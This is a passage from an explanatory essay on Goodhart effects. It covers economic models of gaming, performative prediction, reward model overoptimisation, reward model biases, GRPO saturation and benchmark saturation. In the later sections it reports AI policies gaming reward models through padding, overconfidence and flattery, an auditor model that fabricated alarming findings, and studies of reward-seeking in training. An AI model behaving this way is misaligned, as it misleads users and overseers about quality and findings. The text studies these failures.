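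*Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (Frame, 2017) reviews the American studies and suggests that the trouble came from visibly riskier lending rather than from securitization itself. This explains the rise in defaults better than the model's failure to predict it, since the model already included credit scores, loan-to-value ratios and documentation. But it didn't include every visible risk. Interest-only loans, for example, became popular in these years but are not among the predictors that Rajan and colleagues list.

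Kiefer and Mayock (2020) present a more serious challenge in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* They used servicing records for millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. They trained models on loans from one period and tested them on loans from another. Logistic regression and a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, were both often very inaccurate. Both also failed on loans made after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared.

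Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the economy. A borrower with a given credit score and down payment faces different risks before a boom than before a slump, so a model fitted in one period predicts poorly in the other. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally made the logistic models more stable but did little to stabilize the random forest.

This shows that a default model can fail without securitization, though it doesn't show that securitization was harmless. The gap between low- and full-documentation loans remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for house prices, and the two kinds of loan came largely from the same neighbourhoods. But they had no data on how much each lender securitized, so they compared years, and other things also changed between those years. Lenders' adaptation probably caused a substantial part of the error, but its exact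 share is uncertain. Banks that monitor their credit models have to allow for both adaptation and other changes.

Refitting the model each year cut the error by about 40% for loans from 2005 and 2006, but each new model was still fitted to loans from before the latest change. Researchers have since run similar tests on reward models, retraining them as the policy's outputs change.

### When some people are better at gaming

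In the mortgage case the documents stayed accurate while their meaning changed. People can also change the data directly, and the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have analysed what this does to the information in a score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, give each person two traits. One is the "natural action", meaning what the person would do if nothing depended on it, which can stand for quality. The other is gaming ability, or how cheaply the person can push the score up. In a simplified form:

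Score = quality + stakes × gaming ability

If everyone is equally able to game the measure, it loses no information. The ranking stays the same, as it did when every clinic added 20 points, and anyone who knows about the gaming can subtract its effect.

Now suppose that gaming ability varies between people, is independent of quality, and has the same spread. Measure both traits as distances from their averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the scores is then 1 + stakes², and their covariance with quality is 1, so:

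Correlation of score with quality = 1 / √(1 + stakes²)

| Stakes | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with quality | Correlation with gaming ability | Better person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 65% |

The last column again assumes bell-shaped distributions. At stakes of 2, the score mainly measures gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik also conclude, in general terms, that higher stakes make the score more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

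The spread of scores more than doubles while the score loses most of its validity. This limits Meyer's argument about running down, because a manager who watched only the variance would think the measure was getting better at separating good performers from poor ones. Checking reliability wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the example has no measurement error. The differences in scores are real, as they were in the money market funds' yields, but here they increasingly reflect gaming ability.

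The result changes if quality and gaming ability are related. On a sales website, sellers with poor products may also be the most willing to buy fake reviews. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two traits and stakes of 1, the spread of scores is the same as without gaming, but their correlation with quality falls from 1 to 0.5. In schools the relation may be positive, because pupils from richer families often have better teaching and more coaching for the test. If the correlation between the traits is +0.5 at the same stakes, the correlation between score and quality is still 0.87.

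All of this assumes that gaming ability has no value of its own. That is reasonable for fake reviews, but a pupil who studies hard for a test may be more likely to study hard later. A college that cares about both traits could learn more from a high-stakes test than from a low-stakes one.

### Choosing a weight when people respond to it

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision maker whose own rule determines how much people gain from manipulating their data. For example, a college might award scholarships in proportion to test scores. The more weight it gives the score, the more applicants gain from raising it. The college wants each award to match the applicant's quality, and judges its rule by the average squared gap between the two.

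If the two traits are again independent and applicants game the test in direct proportion to its weight, the best weight on data from before the scholarships is 1. When the college uses that weight, applicants game the test, and a new regression gives a weight of 0.5. They game less at 0.5, so the next regression gives 0.8. Each new weight is 1 / (1 + old weight²), so the sequence continues with 0.61 and 0.73 and settles at 0.68.

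Frankel and Kartik show that the college can do better by choosing 0.59. Their formula for the average squared gap gives these results:

| Rule | Weight on the score | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same award for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Weight from data before any gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Weight that retraining settles on | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, a college that relies on the old data does no better than one that ignores the test. Retraining removes most of the loss. Lowering the weight to 0.59 adds a small further gain by discouraging gaming, which makes the scores more informative. A small cut from 0.68 barely worsens the college's use of the data, because 0.68 is the best weight for the data it produces, and the improvement in the data outweighs this loss.

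The college has to keep to its decision, which is difficult because a new regression at a weight of 0.59 would give 0.74, and adopting the higher weight would bring back the gaming. Competition makes this even harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose business to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the equivalent of 0.68.

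There is some field evidence that allowing for people's responses helps. *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* describes an experiment in Nairobi, Kenya, that used a custom-built app and decision rules trained to anticipate how people would change their behaviour. These rules outperformed ones from standard machine learning. Making them public reduced their accuracy only slightly, which matters because secrecy is the usual defence against gaming.

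### Classification as a game

Lenders often need to make a yes-or-no decision instead of a graded award. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models such decisions as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant then changes characteristics if a favourable decision is worth the effort or expense. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly according to the original characteristics. The model assumes that Contestant knows enough about the classifier to choose the best response.

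For example, a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest score is at least 60. Approval is worth 10 units of effort to an applicant, and each extra point takes 1 unit. If the lender sets the cutoff at 60, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more will reach it. If it raises the cutoff to 70, only those with an honest score of at least 60 will reach it. The lender then approves exactly the right people, but everyone who began between 60 and 70 now scores exactly 70 and has spent effort on points that give the lender no new information about them.

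A higher bar works because everyone faces the same cost per point. If some applicants pay only half as much, they can gain 20 points for the same money. With the bar at 70, they will get approved with an honest score of 50, and no single bar can be right for both groups.

Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding classifiers with almost the lowest possible error when costs are "separable". Roughly, the cost of a change is then the value of the new characteristics minus the value of the old ones, as when each point has a fixed price. They also show that finding the best classifier is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to classifiers that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. No algorithm can find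 one in polynomial time unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same. Both hardness results concern the worst cases, and an ordinary lending decision may be much easier.

### Repeated retraining

In strategic classification, Jury chooses a model once, anticipating how people will respond. In practice, organizations often wait for people to respond and then fit the model again. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, provides a general theory of this repeated fitting. It covers any setting where a model's predictions change the data, with strategic classification as a special case.

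The theory starts with a function that maps each model to the data that will appear when it is in use. Under repeated risk minimization, the developer collects the data the current model has produced, fits the model with the lowest average error on that data, deploys it, and repeats the process. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

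A simple case has one number to predict, the average recorded score. Without any model, the average would be 10. Once a model is in use, people respond to its prediction:

Recorded average = 10 + e × last prediction

Here e is the strength of the response. The developer always predicts the most recent average.

| Training round | Prediction, e = 0.5 | Prediction, e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
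| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | grows without limit |

Each change in the prediction is e times the one before. When e is 0.5, the changes shrink and the prediction approaches 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20. When e is 1.2, the changes grow, and each retraining makes the next error larger.

In the general theorem, retraining converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model, meaning ε < γ/L. Here ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature, and L limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change. For squared error in the simple case, γ and L are equal and ε is e, so the condition is that e is below 1.

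At the stable point of 20, the model predicts the recorded average exactly, although half of that average is a response to the model. If the response is gaming, the target is still at 10 and the score is twice what it should be. If the response is real improvement, the target is also at 20 and the score is correct. The prediction error is zero in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell perverse learning from positive learning. Mortgage lending is easier in this respect, because default is itself what investors want to predict. Once lending practices stop changing, a retrained default model can become accurate again.

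A stable model is also not necessarily the best one available. *Performative Prediction* distinguishes stable models from optimal ones, which have the lowest error after people have responded to them. In the scholarship example, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59.

### Where the guarantees stop

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The scholarship example shows another way this can happen. Suppose gaming is three times as sensitive to the weight as before, so that each new weight is 1 / (1 + 9 × old weight²). The weight starts at 1, moves to 0.10, then 0.92, then 0.12, and ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the college relies heavily on the test, gaming makes the scores look almost worthless. When it nearly ignores the test, applicants stop gaming, the scores look excellent, and the college goes back to relying on them.

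*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on several past rounds of data can converge in cases that the guarantee for the latest round alone doesn't cover. Its guarantee is strongest with two rounds, and with more than five it covers fewer cases than the guarantee for the latest round alone. If the college fits each new weight to its last two rounds of data, the weight stops swinging and settles at about 0.40. But in the simple case with e at 1.2, where every prediction is higher than the last, pooling two rounds only slows the growth.

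Even when retraining converges, it reaches the stable point only in the limit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice developers stop when the updates become small enough. If people respond strongly, updates can be small while the prediction is still far from the stable point. With e at 0.95, the stable prediction is 200, but a developer who stops at the first update smaller than 1 point will end up at about 181.

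Many real decisions also violate the condition on how the data respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the data can change abruptly when a decision maker applies a cut-off to a prediction. If a lender approves everyone with a predicted score of at least 60, a slight change in the model can move an applicant from 59.9 to 60.1, and that person then gets a loan. If many applicants score close to 60, a change that small can produce a large change in the next round's data, and the original convergence theorem no longer applies.

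## Why can a reward model's scores rise while the answers get worse?

In the lending and scholarship examples, people changed their behavior in response to a model. When developers train a policy, the training algorithm changes the policy's answers, and the reward model usually stays fixed. At first, higher-scoring answers tend to be better. If training goes on long enough, quality can peak and then fall while the score keeps rising.

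### How training finds the grader's errors

Suppose the answers used to fit a reward model are 50 to 300 words long, and their quality rises by one point per 100 words because longer answers contain more useful information. A reward model that gives one point per 100 words will fit the data well. Beyond 300 words, each additional 100 words is padding and lowers quality by one point, but the training data contain no answers that long, so nothing corrects the reward model's rule. Training therefore keeps making the policy's answers longer, even past 300 words. Between 300 and 600 words, the score rises from 3 to 6 while quality falls from 3 to 0.

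Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also illustrate this process with answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

A reward model can also make rare errors on familiar kinds of answers. Suppose it greatly overrates 1 answer in 1,000, which would hardly affect its accuracy on a test of ordinary answers. If a developer generates 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is overrated, in which case the developer will probably keep an overrated answer. In reinforcement learning, the error stops being rare, because each time an overrated answer scores highly, the algorithm makes similar answers more probable.

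This is perverse learning, but without the intent of the staff who gamed their bonus formula at Global Financial Services. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from the adversarial case, where the policy actively manipulates the grader. They thought their models were too weak to do that and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones. Current models are far more capable, so the warning matters more now than in 2022.

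Random error alone would not make the answers worse. If a score equals quality plus independent, bell-shaped error that averages zero, Gao and colleagues' analysis gives:

Expected quality = average + (score − average) × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The fraction at the end is the reliability from Norman's formula. With a reliability of 0.8, answers that score 10 points above average are 8 points better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but quality still rises as the score rises. Quality falls only if there are other kinds of errors, such as errors that grow as answers become less like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues expect that such answers caused most of the fall in their experiment.

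### An experiment with a simulated judge

Measuring overoptimisation takes very many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues simulated them. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, served as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved. On their scale, the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold-standard scores.

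They optimised using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. The KL divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 6 nats.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold-standard scores:

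Best-of-n: quality = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a represents the gain from optimisation, and b represents how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, still predicted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

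The table works through the reinforcement learning formula with a at 1 and b at 0.4.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 196 | 14.0 | −0.78 |

Quality peaks where its slope, a − b − b × log d, is zero. This gives log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the divergence is about 20 nats. Quality falls back to its starting level where b × log d equals a, at a d of about 12.2, or 148 nats. Gao and colleagues observed that the reward model's score grows roughly in line with d, so the score at 148 nats would be about 2.7 times as high as when quality peaked. A developer who saw only the score would conclude that the policy had improved throughout.

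The curve is fairly flat near the top, and quality stays within 7% of its peak between 9 and 36 nats, so a developer does not need to stop at exactly the right point. Larger reward models have a lower b, and small changes in b greatly affect the peak. If b fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak would rise from 1.8 to 3.1 and would occur at 106 nats.

More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results, but going over the same data four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

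KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling would need more than a billion answers to each prompt to reach 20 nats, whereas reinforcement learning reaches it in an ordinary training run. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal reward model scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

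The experiment's main weakness is its simulated judge. People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and training can exploit their mistakes as well as the reward model's. An experiment that treats a reward model as the truth cannot detect this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve with GPT-4 as the judge, using methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model, when a policy goes too far in fitting the preference data directly.

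### Which errors do policies exploit?

Many known errors in reward models concern how an answer is written. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking.

Researchers tested for length bias by taking correct and incorrect answers to school math problems and having a language model expand the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model picked the correct answer at a high rate when it was long, but did no better than chance when both answers were ordinary length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

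All five models rewarded a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, every model tended to give the higher score to the one without the hedge, even though a hedge on a wrong answer gives the user a useful warning.

One test for flattery used only questions that each reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the highest score in 24% to 63% of cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces this bias to preference data in which agreement with the user correlates with approval. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes policies more flattering.

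The position of the correct answer in a list of options changed the results by 2% to 28%. Rewards also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's style. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's biases for length, hedging and position by removing a single direction from its internal activity. This did not work for flattery, because it also lowered the scores of answers that agreed with users who were right. The flattery bias is hard to remove because agreement is partly a sign of a good answer.

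These tests measure the reward models, and a bias in a reward model does not guarantee that a policy will exploit it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model against one of the same five reward models (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). After 600 steps, the language model's stated confidence and factual accuracy had not changed. They then repeated the training with a length penalty, using four runs at each setting.

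| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedges take up words and reward models score their absence as confidence, so optimization shifted from making answers longer to making them sound more confident. Shorter answers may also leave the policy less room to work out a fact, so the extra confidence may not explain the whole loss of accuracy.

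Such side effects depend on which features occur together. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to posts from people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore also favour flattery, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant increase in flattery in their training runs.

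They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real correction from one that only moves the problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four starting policies and pairs each with the same reward model, correction and test set. The test results are identical in all four cases, but training produces a real improvement in one, an improvement with a new bias in another, and worse answers in the other two. The outcome depends on how the reward model scores the answers that training leads to, and the test set need not contain any of them.

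Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. It also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When such models made up half of the training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a larger model without this training, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

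### How rewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common during training without being what earns the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations:

Change in average trait = selection + transmission

Selection on a trait is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success relative to the average. In training, how much an update raises an answer's probability corresponds to reproductive success. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers contain flattery, and an update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. The share of flattering answers rises to 24%, and this change of 0.04 equals the covariance between flattery and the multiplier. The share rises whether the reward model responds to the flattery or to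 something that usually accompanies it.

Transmission is any change in a trait when the same answer is measured before and after an update. To remove this term, *Trait Hitchhiking* measured traits as patterns of activity in the twelfth layer of a network and trained only the later layers. The training rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems. The sign of a trait's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether the trait became more or less common. The size of the change was harder to predict because the correlations shifted during training.

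*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a paper from the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research checked it on several models and training methods. Their main concern is reward-seeking, in which a policy works towards whatever its grader will reward instead of the task itself. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

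A simple example shows why the amount of computing power has to be fixed. Suppose a developer has enough for 1,000 training steps. If every step uses the same task, a method that works only on that task gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement, as many as reward-seeking does. If the developer spreads the steps evenly over 100 tasks, each specialised method gets only 10, but reward-seeking can still benefit from all 1,000. This assumes that reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks and earns as much reward as the specialised methods. If the policy often misjudges what a grader wants, or can learn a specialised method in 10 steps, training on many tasks gives reward-seeking less of an advantage.

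*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis with a toy model, similarly concludes that reward-seeking can dominate even when it is very improbable at the start, provided that training is varied enough. How often this happens in real systems is unclear. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reward-seeking rose over the training of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. If reward-seeking spreads, overoptimisation will more closely resemble the deliberate gaming that Meyer described among staff, and curves fitted to weaker models may no longer apply.

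### What a KL penalty can prevent

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is most accurate. The best possible policy under the penalty would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Lamparth and colleagues set β at 0.02. At that value, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other would grow by a factor of 148. The increase is the same whether the extra reward comes from better content or from an error in the reward model.

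Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that it worked like stopping the training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but left true quality unchanged, which widened the gap between them. They cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a penalty is useful only to a developer who already knows roughly how far the policy should move.

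Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate that distance to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the gain in quality is at most:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

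The data limits how much the policy can improve because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the quality of any others. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. With 300,000 comparisons, which cover at most 600,000 answers, and p at 1, log N is 13.3, so moving the policy more than about 13 nats cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 8%.

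Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but does not predict how far quality will fall if training continues. It is still useful because it implies that developers with little preference data should keep the policy close to its starting point.

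A KL penalty is weakest against errors that require only a small change from the starting policy. If a policy hedges in half of its answers and training removes every hedged answer without changing the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Making every answer open with a compliment that originally appeared in 1% of them gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats. Both are far below the 20 nats at which quality peaked in the worked example. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially, while a large one may affect neither score nor quality.

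### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If their errors differ, an answer that exploits one model's errors will score lower with the others. Suppose three models score a flattering answer 9, 8 and 3, and all score a plain answer 6. The flattering answer has the higher average, 6.7. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score instead, so the plain answer wins by 6 to 3. But one model's mistake can also give an unusual but excellent answer a low score under this method.

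Averaging the scores of several reward models works well only if the models' errors are independent. If one model's scores have a true variance of 25 and an error variance of 25, their reliability is 0.50. Averaging four such models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 6.25 and raises reliability to 0.80. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging four raises reliability to only 0.62, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.67.

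Reward models are likely to share errors because developers often train them on similar preference data and start from similar language models. In Fein and colleagues' study, the oldest model favoured long answers and several newer ones favoured short answers, so combining them in an ensemble should cancel some of that length bias. But all five models tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged one, and using the ensemble's average or lowest score would not correct this.

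The evidence on ensembles is mixed. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles reduced the harm from overoptimisation, but Wolf and colleagues describe the improvements in earlier research as limited, so they also tried worst-case optimisation. Ensembles also take a lot of computation, because every model has to score every answer during training. For this reason, Wolf and colleagues also tested averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes less computation.

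## How do saturation, selection and withheld results weaken automated graders?

Overoptimisation is the AI counterpart of Meyer's perverse learning. Positive learning, selection and suppression also have AI counterparts, though each works somewhat differently. Positive learning corresponds to saturation, in which the policy's answers become so good that the grader gives nearly all of them the same high score. A common training method then makes the remaining differences look larger than they are.

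### Small differences at full strength

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, often eight, and a grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

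| Scores of four answers | Average | Standard deviation | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.905 | 0.005 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | none |

The first row could come from a program that marks maths answers right or wrong, and the second from a reward model scoring four almost equally good essays. The scores in the second row differ by only a hundredth as much, but they change the policy just as strongly. A health service whose clinics all score between 86 and 90 can decide that the ranking no longer matters, but GRPO rescales whatever differences remain to the same size.

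Identical scores are less dangerous, because they waste computation without pushing the policy in a wrong direction. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often they occur with right-or-wrong marking. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all eight answers in a group get the same mark with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 66% when p is 0.95. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems, they estimate that 44% of groups would give the policy no training signal. Some of those groups came from problems that were too hard rather than too easy, so saturation explains only part of the figure.

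Near-ties do more harm when the grader makes small errors. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the true quality of a group's answers has a standard deviation of 0.10, the reliability of the scores is 0.96. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.01, reliability falls to 0.20, and four-fifths of the variance in the training signal is error. GRPO gives both groups signals of the same size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the lower limit on the squared error of the update.

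*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the obvious remedy of leaving out the division. With a reward model as grader, this raised the trained policy's win rate from 57% to 61% on one public test and from 61% to 68% on a test of creative writing. It made little difference in maths, where the marks were exact. GPT-4o judged the writing, so that improvement was itself measured by an automated grader, but the contrast with maths is what the noise explanation predicts. Without the division, the second group in the table would get signals a hundredth as large as the first group's. The drawback is that small but real improvements also count for very little.

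*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case, not a typical one. It trained models to recommend items and rewarded them according to how many people had named those items. If only one list in a group contains a named item, that list gets the same signal whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. One training run that scaled rewards this way broke down after about 850 steps, but another, on a different model and with a control on length, went well.

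### How soon do rubrics saturate?

Many developers now grade open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks each answer against. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to carry out tasks in a simulated set of apps, with a fixed rubric of 21 criteria. The share of criteria passed reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training steps and stayed there. At 95%, an attempt fails about one criterion on average, and GRPO can turn a difference of one criterion into a full-strength training signal.

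The model still improved when trained on the saturated rubric. It completed 81% of new tasks, compared with 69% before training, 74% after training on random rewards, and 80% after training on the tasks' real pass-or-fail tests. When Gandhi and colleagues generated new criteria throughout training, the pass rate averaged a much lower 67%, but task completion was only one point higher than with the fixed rubric. Task completion reached 85% when they also assigned credit to individual steps. Much of the fixed rubric's benefit may have come in the first 25 training steps, before it saturated.

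Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, directly measured how often groups had identical scores. They trained a single model in alternating phases, first to answer prompts and then to write rubrics. The share of groups with identical scores was between 27% and 32% at four checkpoints up to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so chance could account for a good part of the rise.

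Their evidence on the cause is stronger. They examined 32,653 groups of answers from training with their own method, which retrains the rubric writer when scores bunch together. About a quarter of the groups had identical scores. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. Ties therefore came almost entirely from answers that satisfied the rubric, as expected under positive learning. But perverse learning would produce the same pattern, because the scores came from a small judge model rather than an independent check of quality.

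Evidence from other studies is mixed. *RARE* (2026) counts the original criteria that have given all eight answers full credit at least once, and finds that the count rises faster later in training. This running total cannot fall, so it probably exaggerates how many criteria have stopped distinguishing between answers at any one time. In one set of measurements from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), fewer than 6% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal rubric scores. However, differences between answers to the same prompt made up only about 16–18% of the total variance in the paper's medical and science data. The rest came from differences between prompts, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group average. A developer who looks at the spread of all scores together will therefore greatly overestimate how much of it can guide training.

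Rubrics can also restore differences that a cruder grader misses. *ARBOR* (2026) added rubric scores to a reward for correct answers when training search agents, which are models that look up information. The rubric scores distinguished between attempts in 32–42% of the groups where every attempt had earned the same reward. The effect was strongest where every attempt had failed, because a promising search could still score higher than a hopeless one. But new differences are useful only if they are real, as Norman's bathroom scales illustrate.

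### FrontierMath and other fixed tests

Fixed tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, saturate too. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, became almost useless for ranking the best models within 14 months of its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test, a score that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

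GPT-5.4 Pro's FrontierMath results look like real improvement, although gaming is a reasonable suspicion because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, and gaming would have produced the opposite pattern.

Saturation does less harm to FrontierMath than to a learned grader. FrontierMath's problems have known solutions, so a score of 97.6% means the model solved nearly all of them, however many other models can do the same. Reward model scores have no such fixed meaning, so when they bunch near the top, a developer still has to check whether the answers are good.

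In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and judged 29 highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks evidently saturate within two years, and age makes less difference than one might expect.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, Δ, with the standard error of that gap:

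Saturation = exp(−(Δ / standard error)²)

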